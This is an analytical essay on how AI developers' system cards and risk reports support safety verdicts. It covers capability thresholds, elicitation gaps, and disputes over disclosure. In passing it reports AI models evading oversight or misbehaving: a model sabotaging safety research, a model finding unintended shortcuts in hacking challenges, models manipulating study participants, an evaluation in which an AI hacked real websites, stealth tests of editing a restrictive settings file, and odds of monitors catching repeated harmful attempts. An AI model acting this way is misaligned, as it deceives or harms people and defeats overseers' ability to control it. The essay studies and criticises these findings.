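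SecureBio tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. It found mixed changes since earlier models and no sudden jump in biological capability. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and also runs separate filters to detect them. SecureBio's more important finding was that, with the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests related to evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected the public anyway, but without the second layer of protection OpenAI had intended.

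### From cut-offs to written judgements

For Claude 3, Anthropic specified in advance which test results would count as a warning, but it later relied less on such cut-offs. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that this was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. The new version gives less weight to tests that rule a dangerous capability in or out, and more to an overall assessment of the risk. The part of the card that reports on the policy is 31 pages long and doesn't cover cyber.

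The change came partly because the higher thresholds are difficult to express as scores. No test can directly measure whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists in a field, so Anthropic has to base its argument on several imperfect tests.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It judged the model too weak at open-ended ideation, and at recovering from critical errors, to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But it thought the model might already be able to replace a top expert in a few areas, and could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and significantly raise their chances of success. Anthropic then released Fable 5, the public version, with new filters on advanced biology research.

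A table of passes and failures would have left out most of this. Readers learned that Anthropic considered the model dangerous even though it was below the threshold, and why. But they lost a fixed standard to hold the company to, since a company can always describe one more weakness. Anthropic's definitions also changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in cards from different months.

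Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Mythos 5 as if it had. OpenAI also used the verb "treat" for ChatGPT agent. Treating a model as dangerous is sensible when in doubt, because wrongly restricting a harmless model is usually a much smaller mistake than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. But it makes the card less informative about what the model can do, because Anthropic may then spend less time finding out.

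### Judging a model by comparison

Anthropic also came to base many of its verdicts on comparisons with other models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. If a model has not crossed a threshold, a model that is weaker in every relevant way has not crossed it either. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic therefore concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison settled much of the question about Opus 4.8's dangerous capabilities before testing began, but the card was still 244 pages long.

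Opus 5.5 was harder to classify because it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Anthropic gave two reasons for placing it below CB-2. Across all the tests, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2. It also had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these weaknesses limited how well it could replace scarce experts.

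The point about weaknesses is more convincing, because higher scores on other tests don't make up for lacking an ability that the experts' work requires. Readers can also check the next card to see whether those weaknesses remain. If a new model overcame them, its developer would need a new argument.

The point about modest differences is weaker, because a series of models could cross the threshold even if each was only slightly better than the last. Any mistake in the verdict for Mythos 5.1 would also carry over to a verdict that relies on it. A mistake would have had smaller consequences, though, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

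Anthropic then used Opus 5.5 as the reference point for smaller models. On its Transparency Hub, which summarizes the system cards in plain language, Anthropic (2026) explains that Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests and so gets the same verdict on the higher thresholds. The two models have similar scores on Anthropic's index of general capability (167.93 and 169.12), but Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new biological weapons, and it gave Sonnet 5.5 narrower biological safeguards.

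Haiku 5.5 is a small model, so Anthropic tested its biological abilities only with automated tests and skipped those that involve human experts and participants. Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was below Opus 5 and well below Mythos 5.1 at the skills relevant to CB-2. But Haiku 5.5 beat both models on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic reported this result and explained that the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. The explanation is plausible, but a shorter card that gave only the overall comparison would have left the result out.

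Comparisons help much less when a new model is more capable than all the earlier ones, as Mythos 5.2 was in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel its ideas were.

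Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know how high Anthropic's estimate of the work saved would have to be to change that conclusion. The estimate had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. A reader can't tell whether another doubling would matter, or whether a low feasibility score would outweigh any amount of saved time. Mowshowitz expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance.

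Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research uses a numerical threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress that it can attribute to AI. It found no such doubling for Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5. It again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but this time Mowshowitz disagreed. He pointed out that METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

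An estimate that uncertain can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR's estimate and Anthropic's criterion may also measure different things, because researchers could work twice as fast without the resulting models improving twice as fast. Even with a numerical cut-off, the developer must therefore decide what to measure and how much of the change AI caused.

OpenAI reached a different verdict on its own model that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, making it the first model the company had deployed externally with that rating. GPT-6.2 Sol, which shares the card, did not reach High. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting this about Astra, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with the rating will be enough when it matters most.

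## What the cards are for: public accountability or a formal determination

Mowshowitz wanted to know how high Anthropic's estimate of saved work would have to go before the company changed its verdict on Mythos 5.2. In asking this, he assumed that a card should let outsiders check the verdict. Rohin Shah heads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). He thinks instead that a card mainly records the company's formal decision that a model is safe enough to release, and that most of the supporting detail belongs in research papers.

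Their disagreement is easiest to follow in the case of Gemini 3 Pro. Google released the model in November 2025 with a model card and a separate 25-page safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3* that the company repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. Rob Wiblin then put several of these complaints to Shah on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. They recorded the interview on December 4, 2025, according to Wiblin's summary, and it came out the following June. Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Google.

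Mowshowitz did not think Google should have held Gemini 3 Pro back. He saw no catastrophic risk in releasing it, although he suspected that Google was playing down how much the model could help with cyberattacks. The argument is therefore about what a company owes its readers even when its decision to release a model is probably right.

### The case for public accountability

Many commentators want a card to warn people when a model is dangerous. As Wiblin put it to Shah, a company that has to publish its results would have to reveal the danger even if it wanted to hide it.

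Suppose a developer has published the same hacking score for each of its last three models. If the fourth model does far better, the developer can either publish the jump or leave out a number that readers expect, and outsiders learn something either way. This only works if the developer publishes the dull results too. If it often leaves numbers out for no particular reason, readers learn very little from a missing one.

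Readers most need evidence when a company declares its own model safe, because that conclusion allows the company to sell it. They had little reason to doubt OpenAI when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, because the rating committed the company to stronger safeguards.

Wiblin also argued that a company can make its promises more believable by being open while little is at stake. Most of the critics accept that current models are safe enough to sell, but they expect later ones to be much more dangerous, and they can forecast how a company will behave then only from how it behaves now.

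A company has little to lose by publishing results while they are mostly harmless, so one that won't do it now probably won't do it when a bad result could delay a major product. But publishing now is weaker evidence that a company would still publish then, because it hasn't yet been tempted to withhold a bad result.

Mowshowitz has since argued that users would soon expose some misleading cards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast from August 2026, he imagined a card that reports good honesty scores for a model that users show to be dishonest within 48 hours. The company would have fooled only the "twenty people who read model cards", and made enemies of them. Users can't check claims about biological weapons in the same way, because hardly anyone will try to make a pathogen with a new model and post the results. For that risk, the card may be the only public evidence.

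### The case for a formal determination

Shah argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that publishing a test properly takes a lot of work, because outsiders need at least the detail and rigor of an academic paper, and often more, to check a result. Companies also try to launch a model as soon as possible after finishing it. A new test is usually good enough to inform a decision well before it is stable enough to publish.

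A company can have a good reason not to publish a test score. A rough test can show that a model is well below a capability threshold even if the score is too imprecise to quote, just as a scale that might be off by five kilos can show that a 12-kilo suitcase is under a 23-kilo limit. If the company publishes the score and then improves the test, it has to explain in its next report why the two scores aren't comparable.

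Shah also thinks scores are much less informative than they look. He questioned what a result like 10 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges would mean. To judge whether a test supports the company's conclusion, someone has to see the tasks and how the company graded the answers, and he would rather have outside auditors do that. Some of the material on weapons is also too dangerous to share widely.

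On this view, the formal statement still has value. Google DeepMind ended its safety report by stating that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its capability thresholds and was acceptable for deployment. It added that the decision had gone through Google's internal approval process. Shah said that Google is "very paranoid" about what it publicly claims to be doing, and that this makes its statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version was full of commitments, and Anthropic later weakened many of them.

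However, a reader who sees only the final determination can't tell whether anyone objected, including the safety staff. Shah said his team's role is advisory, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule its recommendation. Shah considers this normal and sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

Shah also objects to demands that companies show how hard they are trying. He supports the safety community's requests for things that make AI safer, but refuses requests for things that only burden the company and so signal its allegiance. If critics reward visible effort, a company could announce that it spent 1,000 hours examining a model when it had hired contractors and ignored what they found. He thinks such demands make companies less candid, because staff have to say what will please the critics instead of what they think matters.

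Wiblin replied that people often have to judge future behavior by present signals, and that outsiders may not know enough to judge the substance. Shah wanted outsiders to look at other things, such as whether a company tests for cyber and biological misuse, reports the results to governments and plans for future problems. The public can't easily see most of these unless the company describes them somewhere.

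His point about effort is good, because hours worked and pages written are easy to inflate. But Mowshowitz mostly asked for results Google DeepMind already had, and the company could have reported some of them in a single line.

### Persuasion results without a baseline

Google DeepMind tests whether its models can manipulate people, which Mowshowitz praised because other major developers don't treat manipulation as a top-level threat. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model that was told to win them over to a particular position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google DeepMind then compared how many people in each group changed their views, signed a petition or offered to donate.

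The company published the results as odds ratios, including 3.44 and 3.57. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. An odds ratio of 3.57 could mean that the model raised the share of people who changed their minds from 1% to about 3.5%, or from 50% to about 78%. Mowshowitz complained that without the flashcard group's rate, the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly universal success.

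Google DeepMind also tested how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people, but reported only that it did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz reasoned that a company would publish the actual numbers unless doing so would look worse than withholding them, so they "must be pretty bad".

Shah replied that a separate team had done this work. He expected they had picked the graph they thought most important without considering how outsiders would attack it. He was confident they weren't trying to hide anything, and predicted they would publish a more detailed paper, probably in 2026.

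They did so in March. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They also published the raw counts, which give these percentages:

| What participants did | After flashcards | After a model told to persuade | After a model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
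| Switched sides on a public policy | 31% | 46% | about 49% |
| Switched their preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched their preferred health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a cause related to the policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The first three rows cover only people who started on the other side. Participants believed the donations came out of their bonuses, but the charities were fictitious.

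These numbers are much easier to understand than the odds ratios. In the investment row, the model told to manipulate has an odds ratio of 3.44, which happens to match one of the November figures and here means 65% instead of 35%. The effect is large but far from universal. On public policy, the model changed more minds than the flashcards did, but the small difference in donations was not statistically significant.

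The paper also addressed a flaw Mowshowitz had found in the design. In November, the model was told to persuade and allowed to manipulate at the same time, so nobody could tell which had produced the result. Akbulut and colleagues separated the two. On public policy, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was only trying to persuade, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

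Shah's innocent explanation now looks more likely than Mowshowitz's suspicion, at least for the persuasion results. The evidence also somewhat supports Shah's worry about publishing early numbers. The larger study's odds ratios for changes of belief on public policy, the subject closest to the November study, range from about 1.4 to 2.1, well below the November study's 3.44 and 3.57. The two studies had different participants, so the new figures don't correct the old ones, but anyone who relied on the old ones would probably have overestimated the effect.

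The rate of manipulation varied even more, rising from 30.3% in conversations with real people to 64.5% with simulated users. The researchers also corrected some of their published results on which techniques were associated with changes in belief, after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

None of this explains why Google DeepMind left the flashcard group's rate out of the November report. It needed that rate to calculate the odds ratios it published, so leaving it out made the results much harder to interpret without making them more reliable. The paper also covers only Gemini 3 Pro, so readers don't know how much more often that model manipulates people than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

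### Eleven of twelve hacking challenges

Google DeepMind's main cyber test has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each hard challenge is a single professional-level task, such as writing an attack for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found what Google DeepMind called an "unintended shortcut".

Mowshowitz described this as the model hacking the hacking test. He found it more troubling than an ordinary success and thought Google DeepMind had missed its significance. Wiblin put a stronger version of the complaint to Shah, suggesting that Google had treated the shortcuts as a reason not to worry.

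Shah pointed out that Google had counted both challenges as solved, which made the model look more dangerous. He also rejected the word "hacking", since the model had found an easier route through a complicated environment without tampering with the scoring. He said he would have taken the same route without thinking of it as cheating.

The safety report supports him on the counting. If Google DeepMind had dropped the two challenges, the score would have been 9 out of 10, which is about the same. If it had counted them as failures, the score would have been 9 out of 12, still well above the earlier models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the company's alert threshold, which is set lower than the capability threshold to give early warning, so the verdict almost certainly didn't depend on these two challenges.

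The company's experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could "likely" have solved both challenges with the shortcuts closed. Mowshowitz gave the company too much credit when he wrote that it had confirmed this.

He was right that the shortcuts are interesting in themselves. A real attacker doesn't care which route a network's designer intended, and a model that finds unplanned ones may be more useful to that attacker than one would expect from its score. Google DeepMind considered only whether the shortcuts had inflated the score. A few sentences on what the model found would have let specialists judge for themselves, though a full description might have spoiled the challenges for future tests.

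### The second set of cyber challenges

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so that test could no longer show that the model was below the capability threshold. The verdict depended on a newer set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack. The model might have to scout a network, break in, map what is inside and then break in again somewhere else.

Mowshowitz objected that the model had passed the old test, but Google was now relying on a new one "which we aren't showing you at all". Wiblin added that a cynic would find it convenient for a test to be good enough to clear the model but not good enough to describe. Shah, recalling the complaint from memory, accepted that Google had published no quantitative results. He said that the test was still partly under construction, that he was confident it could rule out the model having reached the threshold, and that the details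 would probably change before the next report.

But Google DeepMind did report, in both the summary table and the text, that Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. It called the result preliminary, left it out of the chart and said it hoped to report more later.

A score of zero out of 13 doesn't show how close the model came to completing a challenge. A model that completes three of the four stages in every challenge gets that score, and so does one that never gets past the first stage. The suitcase argument works only if the suitcase is well under the limit, and the score doesn't show whether it is. Google DeepMind could have added the average number of stages completed.

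Shah's worry about having to explain changes later is also weaker here than it was for persuasion, because Google DeepMind was already explaining such changes for the older test. In a few paragraphs of an appendix, it warned that the scores of different models were not strictly comparable, because Gemini 3 Pro had longer attempts and extra tools, including web search.

### A biological threshold that moved

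Mowshowitz's remaining complaint was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold in this area, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

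The change was in the framework, which Google DeepMind had revised two months earlier to focus on how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world. The company described the new alert threshold as better calibrated to that harm. This looked to Mowshowitz like part of a pattern in which companies raise their thresholds as their models approach them.

Shah answered that companies learn from each model where the real dangers are, and improve their tests and their understanding of how an attack would happen. He admitted that from the outside this is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the goalposts.

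A fairly simple way to distinguish them is for a company that changes a threshold to judge the same model by both the old and new standards and publish both results. If the model passes only under the new standard, readers know that the change mattered and can examine the reasons for it. Google DeepMind didn't say how Gemini 3 Pro would have done under the old standard.

The company also left out early results from a laboratory uplift trial with novices, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its experts had considered them. Mowshowitz asked why it hadn't shared them. It had a better excuse for this omission, because the results were preliminary and an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, had run the trial.

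### Papers as the place for detail

Shah's alternative to long cards has worked well for some tests. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published a paper on tests of stealth (whether a model can get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (whether it can work out and use facts about its own environment). To finish the task in one test, a model must notice that a settings file limits the length of its answers and then change that file. The Gemini 3 Pro report could then give the scores briefly and refer readers to the paper for the rest.

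The newest tests often decide the verdict, but they don't have papers yet. By the time a test is stable enough for a paper, it may be nearly too easy for current models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the cyber verdict depended on 13 new challenges with almost no public description, while the older challenges, which had a published method, no longer settled the question.

Shah doubts that many readers would miss the detail. He has asked people in policy and governance what they use Google's reports for, and they sometimes praise the detail on how the company runs a particular test. But when he asks whether they have read the fuller paper on that test, they usually haven't heard of it, though the report may well have cited it. He concludes that the detail matters less to them than they claim. He said that technical readers who build their own tests do find the papers useful.

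Wiblin objected that people read a model card because they are excited about the new model, and that they don't read papers. This would explain Shah's observation equally well. A policy adviser might find two paragraphs on a test useful while everyone is discussing the model, but have no time for a long paper on the same test four months later. Shah was also describing informal conversations, so it is hard to know how typical these readers are.

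The Gemini 3 Pro dispute provides a little evidence for each side. Mowshowitz, one of the most dedicated readers of these documents, noticed that the report lacked a baseline and had a confused experimental design, and the researchers' later paper fixed both. But he missed the result of the new cyber test, which was in the summary table, and wrote as if the company had shown nothing of the test.

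### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how quickly models become dangerous. Shah expects abilities to improve fairly smoothly. He argues that a company that sets its alert thresholds low enough will get a warning well before a model is dangerous, and can even rely on tests of the previous model. In that case, a paper published a few months after release is soon enough. It is much less useful if abilities jump, or if releases come so fast that the paper describes a model the company has already replaced. The Gemini models went from solving six hard cyber challenges to solving 11 in one generation, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5.

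Shah makes an exception for how a model tends to behave, because he thinks this depends on the details of training and can change sharply from one model to the next. A tendency to manipulate people seems to be one such trait, so by his reasoning developers should check it before each release. Google DeepMind did check it and found an increase, but did not publish the size. To judge whether the model had reached its threshold, it relied mainly on whether manipulation succeeds, and found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz thought the chart suggested otherwise for changes of belief, and that if the difference wasn't statistically significant, the study was too small to rely on. The raw counts for both models would let readers check whether it was significant.

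It is also unclear how often delayed results are eventually published. The manipulation paper came out as Shah had predicted. But when Google released its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mowshowitz found only a quick summary of the safety tests (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*). If most of the details missing from a card are published within a few months, readers only have to wait for them, but if most never appear, papers are mostly not filling the role Shah gives them.

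The hardest question to settle is whether openness now predicts good conduct later. Shah rejects the idea that a company should publish more simply to prove its good intentions, but he too reasons from past conduct when he trusts Google's statements because Google has been careful about making them. He and Wiblin therefore agree that a company's record is evidence but disagree about which parts of it to look at. Testing who is right would require comparing how much companies disclosed about their harmless models with what they did when a test result threatened a launch, but the public rarely learns that this has happened unless the company discloses it.

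## The objection that longer reports still do not support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report plenty of test results but rarely explain why those results mean their models are safe. If he is right, a longer card is not necessarily more convincing. His objection is separate from the dispute between Shah and his critics, which is about how much detail a company should publish.

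His argument, from June 2025, has four premises:

1. Companies claim that their models are safe because of how the models did on dangerous-capability evaluations.
2. The results often look strong, and sometimes match or beat those of human experts.
3. The companies seldom explain why such results are compatible with safety, or which results would have changed their minds.
4. Weak elicitation means that the models' real abilities are greater than the scores suggest.

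He concludes that the reports mostly fail to support the companies' claims. That doesn't mean the models were dangerous, since a company's claims about its model can be true even if its report doesn't support them.

The higher the scores, the more readers need to be told how the results support the conclusion. When GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking tasks, no explanation was needed. By 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI still judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at the tasks, and did not specify how much success would be sufficient.

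### Three verdicts from 2025

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them in its High capability category. It reported o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one test as close to saturated, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought otherwise.

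OpenAI started treating ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, a month after his post, so "on the cusp" was a fair warning. But readers could not tell from the o3 results which side of the threshold o3 was on, or what was still missing.

Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that the model did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red teaming but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human baseline. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger than one. He was less critical of the cyber results, which were low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not published its threshold there either.

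Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its judgments. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but since Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, Sonnet 4 could have been weaker and still dangerous.

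Anthropic's cyber results in the Claude 4 card had a similar gap. Anthropic named two groups of network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, but published the number that Opus 4 solved for only one of them. For the other, a set of three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had already passed two of the three. The card spent 36 pages on dangerous capabilities, so there was enough space to report the missing result.

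For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic warned that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the models were below the LAB-Bench threshold but did not repeat the warning.

### How much elicitation can change a score

Stein-Perlman's evidence of weak elicitation comes from a few cases where somebody ran or scored the same test in two ways. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic acknowledged that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's.

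Meta published low scores on a set of cyber tests and inferred that its models were not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but the original tests gave no good reason to think so.

Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. The higher figure is probably more realistic for that work, because a researcher can run several versions of a program and keep the best one. Someone making a biological weapon would find it much harder to tell which of ten sets of instructions was right, so counting the best of ten answers could overstate the danger.

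Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples prove that elicitation can make a very large difference, but they don't show how often it does. They therefore can't support his statement that reported abilities are substantially below the real ones overall.

### Replies to Stein-Perlman

None of the companies answered in the comments on the post, but several readers did. One defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests leave out much of what makes a person useful, such as keeping track of a long project and learning on the job, so a model could beat experts on every question and still be of little help to a terrorist. This is a good reply to the premise that the results look strong. It also shows why the missing explanation matters, because a company that believes this could explain it in a paragraph for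 biologists to judge. The same reader couldn't see how this argument would make Opus 4 dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

Stein-Perlman himself suggested that the tests may not matter much, since he didn't expect them to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. This now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was rated Critical in cybersecurity. But OpenAI was announcing that its model was dangerous, and Stein-Perlman's complaint is about companies announcing that a model is not dangerous.

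He wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which he thinks should be easy. He also wants better elicitation and some way of holding companies to account, and he concedes that these would take more resources.

### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 card

A year later, Anthropic's cards were more than twice as long. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses the quality of the reporting in the 319-page Fable 5 card. Researchers led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

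They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Tests of weapons-related capabilities are even harder to repeat, because outsiders usually can't get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and developers keep many of the questions secret.

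The researchers also thought that Anthropic had disclosed bad news quietly, under a reassuring headline. Their main example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to evaluate its behavior. Mythos 5 was also worse at blocking prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and handling conversations about self-harm. Simula considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic was presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

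These setbacks mostly concern behavior and safeguards, not whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The sabotage result also matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model that undermines tests of itself could undermine a weapons test. But "seven times more likely", like Google DeepMind's odds ratios, means little without the starting rate.

Simula also criticized Anthropic for adding a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This seems to be the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. Anthropic revised its description of that safeguard two days after publishing the card, and the safeguard now passes requests to an Opus model instead.

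Simula found setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It rated Anthropic above both OpenAI and Google on comparisons with other models and on disclosure of contamination (whether a model saw test answers during training). However, it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

### Risk reports as the place for the argument

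A company could answer Stein-Perlman that its system card presents only the evidence and that it makes the argument in another document. Anthropic can make this defense best. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published a pilot report for the company on the risk of its models acting against people's intentions, along with one review by colleagues and another by METR. Anthropic published a full Risk Report in February 2026. Its April update for Mythos Preview included a section on observations that could change its assessment, which is almost exactly what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

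The February report did not fully solve the problem. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section using some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and unhelpful framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

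METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written after Anthropic proposed changes, still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

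The August 2026 report is better on this subject. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can disagree with that estimate, but they can now see how far below it the models are and check whether the next one gets closer.

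### How the numbered claims fit together

The August report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left out cyberattacks.

The part on models' intentions has the most explicit structure. Anthropic calls a model misaligned when something in its processing is unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable and could influence what it does. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent. It then gives eight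 claims as reasons to think the total is small.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Probably true for now, though he doubts the evidence |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, if only catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about some of the reasons |
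| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Probably true, but weakly argued |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Doubts several of the arguments |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7. Its list of eight ways a catastrophe could happen is sufficient | Disagrees |
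| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately is low | His best guess too, but not obvious |

This format lets critics point to the exact step they reject. Anthropic also states how the steps depend on each other, and concedes that if models can act covertly after all, many of the later claims also fail.

One argument for the fifth claim is that a model would have to try something harmful many times to succeed, and Anthropic would notice at least one attempt. If its monitoring had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of 20 attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and a single blind spot can hide all of them. Mowshowitz gives the example of an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only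 when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. It wrote that its arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it had raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. So the rating did not follow from the eight claims alone. Mowshowitz also noticed that the claims couldn't add up to "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk in the eighth alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He would have been inclined to choose "medium", but noted that these terms have no strict definition.

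Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos 5 wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Simula made a similar complaint about the card. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them with the report.

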